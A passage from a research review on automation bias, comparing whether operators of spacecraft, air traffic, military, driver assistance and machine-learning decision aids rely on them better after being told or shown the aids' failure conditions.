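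Every student heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Then they practised on ten faults. The aid handled all ten correctly for half the students, the information group. For the other half, the experience group, it raised no alarm for two of the faults. After every practice unit, the experimenter went over each student's record of faults to make sure that the experience group noticed both misses.

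The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. At the first miss, 80% of the information group failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of the experience group.

These percentages fit eight of ten students and two of eleven. The experimenters excluded one student and kept 23, so two members of the information group seem to be missing from the comparison. Even if both had caught the fault, the gap would still be wide: eight of twelve would have missed it in the information group, compared with two of eleven in the other.

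The gap disappeared at the second miss, which 22% of the information group and 18% of the experience group failed to notice. The information group had learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the experience group had learned from two during practice. But they learned it by missing a fault that could have been dangerous in a real spacecraft.

The lesson was also narrow. Before faults appeared, while the aid was reporting that all was well, the experience group made 19 checks a minute and the information group made 14. When the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it. At the final fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair that the aid suggested, with no difference between the groups.

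Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) with the opposite arrangement, in which the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they didn't check more while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became wary of the function they had seen fail and treated the aid's other function much as before.

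This selectivity is good if the other function is reliable, but if both are weak, an instructor has to stage a failure of each. An aid with three functions, each of which fails under four conditions, might require a dozen staged failures, and some could be hard to simulate. A written list of the failures would be much quicker, if operators acted on it.

We can't tell from this comparison whether they would. The information group heard that the aid could fail, but not when. Nothing in the simulation distinguished the faults the aid would miss, so the experimenters had no failure condition to describe. The experience group also learned roughly how often to expect a miss, two times in ten, which an instructor could have told the information group. A fairer test would give one group a specific description of the failures, let a second group experience them, and do both with a third.

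Trainees might still need to experience a failure as well as hear a specific description of it. Failures they have lived through seem to leave a strong impression. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. The failures had stronger effects than the periods of good performance. An instructor could therefore stage a failure under the condition she has just described, so that trainees learn when to expect it and have a reason to believe her.

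### The claim that instruction cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This conclusion covers both kinds of error in the spacecraft experiment. The students who missed the tenth fault made omission errors, and those who ordered the wrong repair made commission errors.

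The spacecraft experiment is consistent with the claim if "prevent" means eliminate, since 18% of the students who had met failures in practice still overlooked the next one. But that is a large reduction from 80%, so a training manager would be wrong to read the conclusion as "training doesn't help" and cancel the course.

The kind of instruction matters as well. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues studied people who worked alone or in pairs, and taught some of them about automation bias and the errors it produces. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It was about a weakness in the operator, whereas the warning in the spacecraft experiment was about the aid and covered only the fact that it was fallible.

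Neither message gives an operator a reason to check one case over another. If she takes it seriously, she has to check everything more, and under time pressure she will soon go back to relying on the aid. In the FAA experiment, both groups had received a general warning of this sort, and the trained group still did better under high workload. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, written seven years before that experiment, is well supported for warnings about bias, reminders that automation is imperfect, and requests to verify. Applying it to instruction about particular failure conditions is an extrapolation, and the limited evidence suggests the opposite.

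There is still reason to expect only limited success. Of the students who ordered the wrong repair, about 80% had not looked at all the information they needed to check the diagnosis. The other 20%, three or four people, had called up all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong but still followed the diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three routes to a commission error: people may not check the advice fully, may look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or may notice it and discount it.

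Knowing a failure condition should help most with the first, because it identifies the advice that deserves a full check. It might also help with the third. A student who knows that the aid confuses a blocked valve with a faulty sensor can explain why the readings disagree with the diagnosis, so she has less reason to assume that she misread them. A briefing would probably do little for the second beyond making people slightly more alert.

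### Military aids with doubtful answers

With some aids, the operator can tell from the answer when the aid may have failed. A combat identification aid sends a signal towards a possible target and reports a friend if a working friendly transponder replies. If no reply arrives, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. The soldier can see that "unknown" is the doubtful answer, but she also needs to know how doubtful it is.

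In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use an aid better when they know how reliable it is. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without an aid whose reliability varied. Half were told how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did as its reliability changed.

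A hypothetical example shows what appropriate adjustment means. A soldier meets 100 people, 50 friends and 50 enemies. If a quarter of the friends have broken transponders, the aid reports "unknown" for all 50 enemies and an average of 12.5 friends, so 80% of the unknowns are enemies. If half of the friends have broken transponders, only 67% of the unknowns are enemies, so the soldier should require clearer visual evidence before firing than in the first case.

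She has changed her criterion, as Masalonis's trained controllers did. Her change is the right one, because the odds have changed while the figures are no easier or harder to recognise. A shift in bias after instruction is therefore a sign of failure only if its direction or size is wrong for the condition in which it occurs.

Participants in this experiment made good use of a number, although Woroch and colleagues had avoided numbers for fear that people would misuse them. One difference is that a combat aid's figure can apply to a single kind of answer. A soldier who is told that "a third of unknowns are friends" knows how to interpret the "unknown" she has just received, whereas if she is told that "the tool is right 80% of the time", she has to guess which cases make up the other 20%. Even so, knowing the figure may not have been what changed how much participants relied on the aid. Their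 beliefs about its reliability were related to their trust, and their trust to their reliance, but their beliefs were not directly related to their reliance.

In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied systematic failures, which they think account for many failures of real automation. They ran 60 simulated command and control teams, each with one human operator and two software agents that gave advice. This sample was much larger than the FAA experiment's. Operators' knowledge of the agents' reliability affected how they handled inappropriate recommendations and how well their teams performed, which suggests that people can use such knowledge when failures follow a pattern.

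A designer can also display the relevant circumstances and let operators draw their own conclusions. Rovira and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. Their 17 participants redirected surveillance aircraft to new targets at short notice, using a tool whose route recommendations were right 80% of the time. One version of the tool also displayed mission factors that affected whether its recommendation was sound. Participants did worse when the recommendation was wrong, but the extra display partly offset this.

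In contrast to this favourable result, Vogl and colleagues found that Army aviators monitored less well with transparent displays. The two results are compatible if the effect of added information depends on how directly it bears on the decision. A planner choosing a route needs to know whether the data behind it are out of date, but an aviator already flying may not need to know why the automation took over a task.

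*The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013) directly compared information about the circumstances with information about the aid's method. In a simplified air traffic task, 32 participants estimated the probability of a conflict from noisy data, with an aid that used the same data. Some saw only the aid's estimate, while others also saw its strategy, how variable the data were, or both. Participants who saw the variability made better judgments than those who saw only the estimate. This favours information about the circumstances, at least when noise in the data causes the aid's errors, though participants saw it on a live display rather than in training beforehand.

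### From novices to professionals

Woroch and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over unchanged to working traffic managers. Experienced managers have their own solutions to familiar problems and may ignore a tool that proposes different ones, even when they are busy. They may also stop using a tool that requires extra steps. Woroch and colleagues suggest that training for experienced managers focus on where the tool helps, such as finding solutions faster or handling situations they rarely face.

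Novices who accept too much of a decision aid's output need to be warned where it is weak, but experts who already distrust it may need to be told where it is strong. The four cells in the FAA slides cover both, but the experiment included no experts, so it could not test whether this information helps them.

In later work for the FAA, Woroch and Zingale (2019) ran a second part-task experiment, reported in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, and recommended that trainees work at their own pace and receive specific feedback. In the same year, Zingale and Woroch turned the research into advice for developers and instructors in their *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*. Its training guidelines draw partly on the studies of novices and partly on workshops with six controllers. Workshops can show what controllers want to know about a tool, but not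 whether that knowledge would improve their decisions.

Nobody appears to have repeated either air traffic experiment with working professionals since 2020. Vogl and colleagues studied professionals, but not instruction about failure conditions. Masalonis's experiment with controllers therefore remains the closest test of such training on people who do the job. The controllers became more willing to report conflicts but not more accurate overall. FAA staff who were new to the task showed the clearest gain in performance.

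A convincing replication with two groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, and few control centres could release 128 controllers. The experimenter could use fewer by testing each controller before and after training and comparing the improvement with that of an untrained group. The scenarios would have to include high workload, since that is where the novices gained, and enough of the tool's failures, both on and off the list, to show what controllers overlook when they know which failures to expect.

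## Driver assistance in simulators and on the road

Far more people supervise automation while driving than in control rooms, and nobody requires them to train for it. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind slower traffic. Lane keeping assist steers the car to keep it in its lane. DeGuzman's thesis *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023) cites 2021 figures for the United States, where adaptive cruise control was available on 92% of new models and both systems were available on half.

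Driver assistance systems control the car instead of advising the driver. If cruise control fails to react to a stopped lorry, the car keeps moving towards it and the driver has a few seconds to notice and brake, whereas an air traffic controller whose conflict detector misses a conflict still has the radar picture in front of her. The driver decides whether to switch the system on, how closely to watch while it is working, and when to take over, rather than whether to accept a recommendation.

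The limits of driver assistance are also unusually well defined. Owner's manuals typically list situations where a system may not work, such as a stationary vehicle ahead or faded lane markings. Manufacturers have therefore been telling ordinary users about failure conditions for years, though mostly in print and without checking that anyone has read the manuals.

### Limits that drivers read about but never meet

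Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how much the first description of a system affects people's trust and understanding. They divided 51 people into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description that covered all the potential failures, another read an idealised one that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect one. They then tracked the participants' trust and understanding over several weeks.

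Drivers who had read about more limits trusted the system less at first. According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a dissertation from the same research programme, leaving the problems out of the description raised trust and acceptance only temporarily. Both declined steadily as drivers ran into unexpected limits. Limits that drivers already knew about reduced their trust less.

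Drivers who started with an incomplete or wrong description also came to understand the system more realistically as they gained experience. But experience can only correct beliefs about situations that occur, and drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same kind of forgetting on real roads, where 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove a test car with it ten times.

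Some of this forgetting may be reasonable. Suppose a driver reads that cruise control can lose track of the car ahead on bends, then takes 200 bends without trouble. She has learned that her system copes with ordinary bends. But if she has never approached a stationary car with cruise control on, she has no evidence about how it would respond. If she also forgets the manual's warning about stationary cars, she loses the only protection the manual gave her in that situation.

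Most drivers encounter few of a driver assistance system's limits. In Dikmen and Burns's (2016) survey of Tesla Autopilot users, 62% had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour, but only 14% had experienced two or more. Ordinary driving will therefore do little to remind people of a long list of limits.

Forgetting a system's limits matters because drivers react better to limits they know. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control. Drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. Those who knew about the limit they encountered took over sooner.

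Some drivers fail to act even when they have recently learned about a limit. Victor and colleagues (2018) taught drivers about a system's limits in a classroom and then reminded them on a test track to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Even so, 30% hit an inflatable stationary car, and many of them said they had trusted or expected the system to deal with it.

Knowing why an aid fails may not help much either when events move fast. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) explained to some drivers how a car's sensors work and how far they reach. These drivers were no better than uninformed ones at deciding when they would need to take over, probably because they found it hard to remember the explanation and apply it as the traffic changed.

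### A list of limits or a duty to watch

Since drivers forget much of a long list, they might do better with a simpler message. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared two training videos, each about eight minutes long. One listed 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping assist may not. The other emphasised the driver's responsibility to watch the road and showed only two failures, caused by a slower car cutting in and by missing lane markings. It showed each failure twice, first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, and then with one who was watching and took over in time.

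The study tested 62 participants online, and about half of them had used both systems before. They watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and at least four weeks later, and said what they would do if both systems were on. Half of the clips required the driver to take over.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they distinguished the clips that required a takeover from those that didn't. People new to the systems improved after either video and were still better weeks later, while experienced users did not change significantly. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same clips again.

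Straight after training, people who had seen the list were more inclined to take over, whether or not a clip required it, and to say that the systems would fail, whatever the situation. Both differences disappeared by the follow-up. The 41 specific warnings therefore had much the same effect as a general one. Compared with the other video, they made people more cautious for a while but no better at telling when the systems would fail or when they needed to take over.

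The list may also have put off potential users. Of the 16 people who saw it and had never used the systems, 7 became less interested in using them, compared with about one in eight in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but people who saw the list often complained that there were too many limits.

With about 30 people in each group, the study had only an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it does not show that the two videos were equally good. Both videos explained how the systems work and showed how far the sensors reach, so the study also did not compare drivers who knew the systems' weaknesses with drivers who did not. In the responsibility group, seven participants said they would do fewer distracting things because the sensors were so limited, while only three cited the driver's role.

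Drivers may forget a long list or treat it as complete. Two participants who had seen the list said they would feel more comfortable with distractions in situations where the systems should work, and one of them called such a situation a "green light". An omission from the list could have worse consequences for a driver than for the controller in the earlier example, because the driver may have only a second or two to notice the unlisted failure.

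The case against relying on general vigilance is that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded everyday driving and found that drivers were five times as likely to browse on their phones with both systems on as with both off. Many of them presumably knew they should be watching the road. Telling drivers only to keep watching also gives them no reason to switch the system off in heavy rain.

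Each message seems better suited to a different kind of failure. Rain, roadworks and worn lane markings usually last for minutes, so a driver who knows that they cause problems can take over in advance. A car can cut in within a second or two, and a driver who looks away for three seconds at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. Knowing that cruise control handles cars cutting in poorly won't help her unless she is looking when it happens.

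DeGuzman followed up the online study with a simulator experiment, published as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). The 40 participants could do a distracting task on a tablet while both systems were on. An attention monitor was set to warn them if they looked away from the road for three seconds. One group watched a video about limits, another a video about responsibility, and the third had no training.

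In the 20 seconds before the first sign of a hazard, the responsibility group took long looks at the tablet (three seconds or more) 75% less often than the untrained group and 65% less often than the group trained on limits. Among participants who took over, those in the responsibility group did so earlier than those in the other two groups. Training on limits did not significantly improve attention or takeovers compared with no training.

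These results favour the responsibility message, but the groups had only 13 or 14 people each. The 95% interval for the comparison with the limits group runs from 4% to 87% fewer long glances. Training affected neither how often participants took over nor how close they came to the vehicle in front, which is the better indication of safety. Participants also drove shortly after watching the video, so the experiment can't show how long the extra vigilance would last.

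The experiment also suggests that specific content helped. Both videos covered vehicles changing lanes, but neither covered the braking events in the experiment. The responsibility group was more likely than the untrained group to prepare for the hazard before lane changes, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, but not before braking events. An acted-out example with a crash may teach a failure condition better than a brief mention in a long list, much as practice failures prepared students in the spacecraft simulation better than a warning did.

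When Zheng and colleagues (2023) added information about the driver's role to training that already covered the system's limits, participants used adaptive cruise control more. Wang (2024) concludes that novice drivers need training in hazard perception as well as in the limits of driver assistance systems.

### Trust after take-overs and malfunctions

Kraus et al. studied a more advanced system, in which the car drove and overtook by itself on a simulated motorway while participants played a game on a tablet. In their first experiment, with 31 participants, the car asked the driver to take over when it reached a limit of its design. Trust fell after this request, even though the system was working as intended, and then recovered. After a second request near the end of the experiment, trust fell again and had not recovered by the final rating.

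Some participants also experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. A second experiment had 47 participants. Some learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and cause such a stop, and they also experienced a stop of this kind during practice. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

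The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale in the groups that had a malfunction during the main drive.

| What participants knew or had practised | Before the malfunction | Straight after | After more driving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment: malfunction in practice, no reason given | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment: no practice malfunction, no reason given | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
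| Second experiment: malfunction in practice and reason given | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped significantly in both groups that were given no reason, but not in the group that was given one. In the first experiment, trust fell even though participants had already experienced a malfunction in practice. This suggests that the explanation helped keep trust steadier in the second experiment, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

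The evidence for this benefit is limited. The two malfunction groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and Kraus et al. tested for a dip in trust within each group but did not directly compare the two dips. The benefit was also brief, since both groups had almost the same level of trust by the end of the drive. The explanation did not appear to lower trust in advance, because trust before the main drive was similar whether or not participants had received it.

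Steady trust was reasonable here because the car handled the malfunction safely. Kraus et al. measured trust but not behaviour, so their results don't show whether informed drivers became more watchful when they saw a white truck.

### Showing the limits while the car is moving

A display can show drivers a system's limit when it matters, so that they don't have to remember it from a manual. Seppelt and Lee have studied displays that continuously show how close the system is to its operating limits, such as whether adaptive cruise control can still keep a safe gap, given the speed of the car ahead and how hard the system can brake. DeGuzman reports that, in Seppelt and Lee's 2019 study, this kind of information was associated with faster takeovers when the system reached its limits.

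Drivers may also need to see what is about to cause the problem. He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) tested a display that combined information about the system's capability with information about surrounding traffic and a request to take over. Drivers kept larger minimum gaps with this display than with one that left out the traffic information. DeGuzman's simulator experiment used the same traffic scenarios and found that training before the drive did not increase the gap. This comparison across experiments is only suggestive, but information given when drivers need it may improve safety in ways that earlier training doesn't.

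However, a display can show only the limits that the car can detect. If the car's sensors miss a stationary vehicle, the driver still needs to know that this can happen and watch for such vehicles herself.

### What owners know about their cars

Between April 2020 and January 2021, DeGuzman surveyed 102 owners of these systems and 262 people who had never used either one, all in the United States or Canada. Owners knew more about the purpose and operation of adaptive cruise control, but they correctly answered only 47% of the questions about its limits, compared with 46% for non-owners.

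Nearly half of the owners wrongly believed that their cruise control would have no difficulty when approaching a stationary vehicle. On some questions, owners did worse than people who had never used the system. For example, 63% of owners failed to recognise that the system might have difficulty if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, compared with 40% of non-owners.

DeGuzman used signal detection theory to separate knowledge from general optimism. Owners were not significantly better than non-owners at distinguishing what cruise control can do from what it can't, but they were more inclined to say that it could do whatever a question described. Both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them and were fairly confident in their wrong answers.

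Drivers' knowledge of the limits of adaptive cruise control may have improved since its early years. Llaneras (2006) found that only 1% of owners knew it would not detect a stopped vehicle ahead. Jenness and colleagues (2008) found that 22% expected it to work poorly or not at all when approaching a stopped vehicle. In DeGuzman's survey, 40% knew it might have difficulty in that situation. The wording of the questions differed between surveys, so these figures give only a rough idea of the trend.

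About half of the owners in DeGuzman's survey had read a manual, and 31% had learned by trial and error. Reading the manual was not significantly associated with knowing more about cruise control, perhaps because some manuals are incomplete. Only 24% of owners knew that cruise control can't apply the car's full braking force, and the manuals of 8 of the 21 manufacturers in the survey did not mention this. Trial and error was the only method significantly associated with better knowledge, but DeGuzman tested many methods, so this could be a chance result. Trial and error would also be a dangerous way to learn how cruise control handles stationary vehicles.

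### Whether knowledge goes with attention

DeGuzman also asked participants how likely they would be to text, eat or do other things while using the systems. Among non-owners, those who knew more about the systems trusted them less, and those who trusted them less said they would do fewer distracting things. Among owners, knowledge was not significantly related to trust or intended distraction. DeGuzman suggests that knowing a system's particular limits may matter less once people have experience with it.

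The survey only weakly supports this interpretation. Owners who knew more about cruise control also tended to trust it less, with a slope a little over half that for non-owners. The difference between the two slopes is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Only 43 owners answered the questions about distraction, and they reported what they would do rather than what they had done.

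Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that drivers who had used both systems before looked at a distracting task for longer than drivers who hadn't. But Larsson and colleagues (2014) found that experienced users took over sooner when something affected the cruise control's performance. Experienced drivers may watch less but still recognise trouble faster when they see it.

By 2025, researchers were studying what to tell drivers besides the limits. In the first experiment of the AAA Foundation's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), all 60 participants learned each feature's purpose, how to switch it on and off, and its limits. The experiment compared three kinds of training content. Because every participant learned the limits, it can help show what to add to a description of them, but not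 whether the description itself helps. A second experiment examined training style and delivery.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, studied whether cars can help drivers understand their role by using meaningful system names and written reminders of responsibility. An earlier experiment by Singer and Jenness (2020) suggests that presentation matters. All participants received information about a system's limits, but some training materials called it "AutonoDrive" and were optimistic, while others called it "DriveAssist" and were more realistic. Participants in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to expect the system to work beyond its limits and spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

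### What surveys cannot show about cause

Even if a survey found a clear relationship between knowledge and attention, it would not show that one causes the other. Cautious people may be more likely to read the manual and also to watch the road. If so, getting careless drivers to read the manual might not make them more attentive. Similarly, owners may be optimistic about cruise control because it has worked well for them, or they may have bought it because they already thought highly of it.

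Inattention can also lead drivers to learn about a system's limits. A driver who often looks away may get a fright when her car drifts out of its lane, and then look up why it happened. If knowing about the limits also makes drivers more attentive, the two effects could cancel out. A survey might then find no relationship between knowledge and attention, even though telling drivers about the limits works.

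To test how different explanations affect where drivers look, a manufacturer could randomly assign the explanations to new buyers and record their gaze over the following months with driver-facing cameras, which some cars already have. The buyers would have to consent, and the recording would need to continue long enough for some of them to forget what they had learned.

Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months, then compared them in a simulator with people who had never used it. Some of the non-users had training based on an owner's manual, and the others had none. The trained group took over from the system fastest, followed by the owners and then the untrained group. Over the six months, the owners became significantly more confident that they knew the system's limits, but their scores on a knowledge test improved only marginally.

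## Experiments that describe a machine-learning aid's error patterns

A car's manual can warn about stationary vehicles because engineers know how the car's sensors and software treat them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an aid that learned its task from examples. Developers give a machine-learning model thousands of labelled photographs, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. No line of code defines a glacier or a woodpecker, so the developers can't tell from the code when the model will fail. They have to run it on new cases and look for something its errors have in common.

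That search can turn up patterns that aren't real. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are completely random. A developer tests it on 1,000 cases, sorts them by subject into 50 groups of 20, and measures its accuracy in each. On average, about two of the groups will contain five or more errors, which makes the model look at most 75% accurate there. If she warns operators about those groups, they will distrust the aid for no reason. She can guard against this by retesting the model on new cases from those groups.

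An error pattern may also be real but match no category that a person can recognise. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that cases which differ for the model can look the same to the person using it. For example, a model might misclassify photographs from one make of camera because of noise that no viewer can see. Its errors follow a strict rule, but an operator who doesn't know which camera took each photograph can't anticipate them.

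### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal and colleagues define a model's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. To find out which boundaries people can learn from experience, they built a game for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the game, workers inspected objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

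Workers could not judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. At these rates, accepting an answer pays only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

In one version, the objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After an early loss, one worker began to reject Marvin's answers for small red circles but still accepted them for small blue ones. The worker then learned to reject those too, made another mistake on a red one, and needed about 45 objects to work out that colour made no difference. An instructor could have explained this pattern in one sentence before the first object appeared.

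Workers scored higher when the aid failed on one combination of two features (such as red squares) than when it failed on two combinations (such as red squares and small circles). Their scores also generally fell as the number of visible features grew. Both changes made the task harder because they increased the number of possible rules. With three two-valued features, 12 different pairs of values could define the errors. With six features there are 60 such pairs, and if two pairs define the errors, there are 1,770 possibilities.

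The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was always right outside the rule but wrong in only 85% or 70% of the cases inside it, more workers chose well as the game went on. When Marvin was also wrong in 15% of the cases outside the rule, the share of workers who chose well barely rose from about half. Weak incentives may explain part of this, because even a worker who knew the rule would have earned an average of only one cent by accepting an answer outside it, compared with four cents in the other versions.

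Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but failed, so ordinary users could find these patterns harder to learn than the results suggest.

Nobody told the workers where Marvin failed, so the experiment measures how hard a pattern is to discover, not how much a description helps. But workers learned least when some errors fell outside any simple rule, as usually happens with real models. Someone who has tested the model on thousands of cases can find such an imperfect pattern much more easily than a user who sees a few dozen, which is a good reason to tell users about it.

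### Telling people where the aid is weak

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about how an aid performs on particular kinds of case. They note that developers in earlier interviews often reported that fixing one problem made the model fail elsewhere, and that the extra training data needed for a fix can be expensive or hard to obtain. A description can help users until the weakness is fixed.

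In the experiment, 225 participants from Mechanical Turk each classified 30 cases in one of three tasks. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an aid, and 25 had the aid with descriptions of its errors. The aid's answers were staged so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group, and one of five in another. A one-sentence description appeared beside each case from a weak group, for example that the aid was 20% accurate on that type of case, or that it confused two particular classes 80% of the time.

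| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy on weak groups, compared with the aid alone | Overall accuracy, compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | No significant difference | Higher |
| Sort satellite images into ten classes | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
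| Identify ten species of bird | Cactus and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Higher for woodpeckers only | Higher |

The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. Participants who worked alone could tell the two species apart. Those who had only the aid followed its wrong answers and did significantly worse than those who worked alone, while those who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who had only the aid. The descriptions thus kept the aid from misleading people who could already do the task.

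Descriptions of the aid's error patterns produced no significant gain on the satellite images. People working alone got about 90% of the images right, so they could correct the aid without being warned.

On the reviews, participants could have benefited from the descriptions without any skill. There are only two possible answers, so if an aid is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed every answer that came with a description and accepted all the others would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed the aid. Participants with descriptions actually did worse on average than if they had always followed the aid.

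Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the aid was probably wrong but not whether they should override it. People without the aid got only 56% of the reviews right, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have been more useful, though people may find it hard to believe that an aid is so consistently wrong.

The paper also reports that descriptions led people to rely more on the aid in ordinary cases, where it was right 95% of the time, but the evidence for this is weak. Such an effect would be valuable because it would mean that people used the warnings to decide when they could relax. Both groups with the aid were more accurate on these cases than people working alone, but the paper reports no significant difference between those who saw descriptions and those who didn't. The same is true of overall accuracy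 in all three tasks. With about 25 people per group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, so descriptions could still have a moderate effect of this kind.

Seeing the descriptions did not significantly change participants' ratings of how much they trusted the aid or how helpful it was. Cabrera and colleagues had expected both ratings to rise. The ratings covered the aid as a whole, so they can't show whether people trusted it less on woodpeckers and more elsewhere.

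Two features of the experiment probably made the descriptions look more useful than they would be in practice. First, everyone with the aid was told it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases. The descriptions therefore partly corrected a false impression that the group without them kept. Second, the weak groups made up a third of all cases. If the aid had been 90% accurate overall, with the same accuracy as in the experiment both inside and outside the weak groups, those groups would have made up about one case in 13, and a description would have had far fewer chances to help.

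Participants also didn't have to remember the failure condition or notice that it applied, because the sentence appeared whenever it was relevant. This is practical if software can recognise the condition, for example by counting exclamation marks. But in the bird task, the experimenters knew the true species of every bird. A real aid wouldn't, so it would have to rely on its own answer, for instance by showing the sentence whenever it reports either woodpecker.

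### Finding weak regions and teaching them

Cabrera and colleagues chose their weak groups partly from research on common failures. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have tried to find such groups automatically and teach people about them before work starts.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used selected examples to teach crowd workers when to rely on a model. With the model's help, the workers answered questions that required combining several pieces of information. The researchers assumed that people treat a new case like a similar example they have already studied, and looked for a small set of examples that would lead such people to rely on the model in the right cases. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better.

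In this study, participants described in their own words the regions where the model was weak or strong, and only half did so accurately. Examples are easy to misunderstand. If a model fails on three photographs of wet city streets at night, the cause could be the rain, the darkness or the city. The participants who described the regions correctly performed better than the others, but they may also have been more able or more attentive, so the comparison doesn't show how much the others would have gained from being told what the regions were.

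*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants' own descriptions with written rules, using an algorithm called IntegrAI.

1. Collect data on people as well as the model. One group does the task alone, which shows where people are accurate. Another does it with the aid but without instruction, which shows when people already choose to use it. The model's answers must come from cases that it wasn't trained on, since it would look too accurate on those.
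2. Convert each case into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar cases have similar numbers. For images, the researchers use a model called CLIP, which places pictures and sentences in the same space, so that a photograph of a wet street lies near the words "wet street".
3. Search this space for a region, which consists of a centre, a radius and weights that determine which differences count most. Each region carries a recommendation either to use the aid's answer or to ignore it. A region must be neither too small nor too large, the same recommendation must be best for most of its cases, and following it must improve on what people do already.
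4. Add that region to the list and search for the next one. If a case falls in several regions, the majority recommendation applies. If it falls in none, people keep to their usual habits.
5. Ask a large language model to describe the cases in each region. Then look for counterexamples, such as cases inside the region that the description leaves out and cases outside it that the description seems to cover, and have the language model revise the description.

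The requirement in step 3 that a rule must improve on people's habits distinguishes this method from a simple search for errors. The gain from a region is

*G* = Σ (loss under present habits − loss under the recommendation),

summed over its cases, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region contains 40 photographs taken into a low sun. People alone are right on 34 of them and the aid on 15. If people use the aid on a random half of the photographs, they get an average of 24.5 right, so telling them to ignore it gains 9.5. If they already ignore it on 36 of the 40, they get about 32 right and the rule gains only about two. The algorithm might then leave the region out, although the aid is just as bad there, and use the lesson for something people don't already know.

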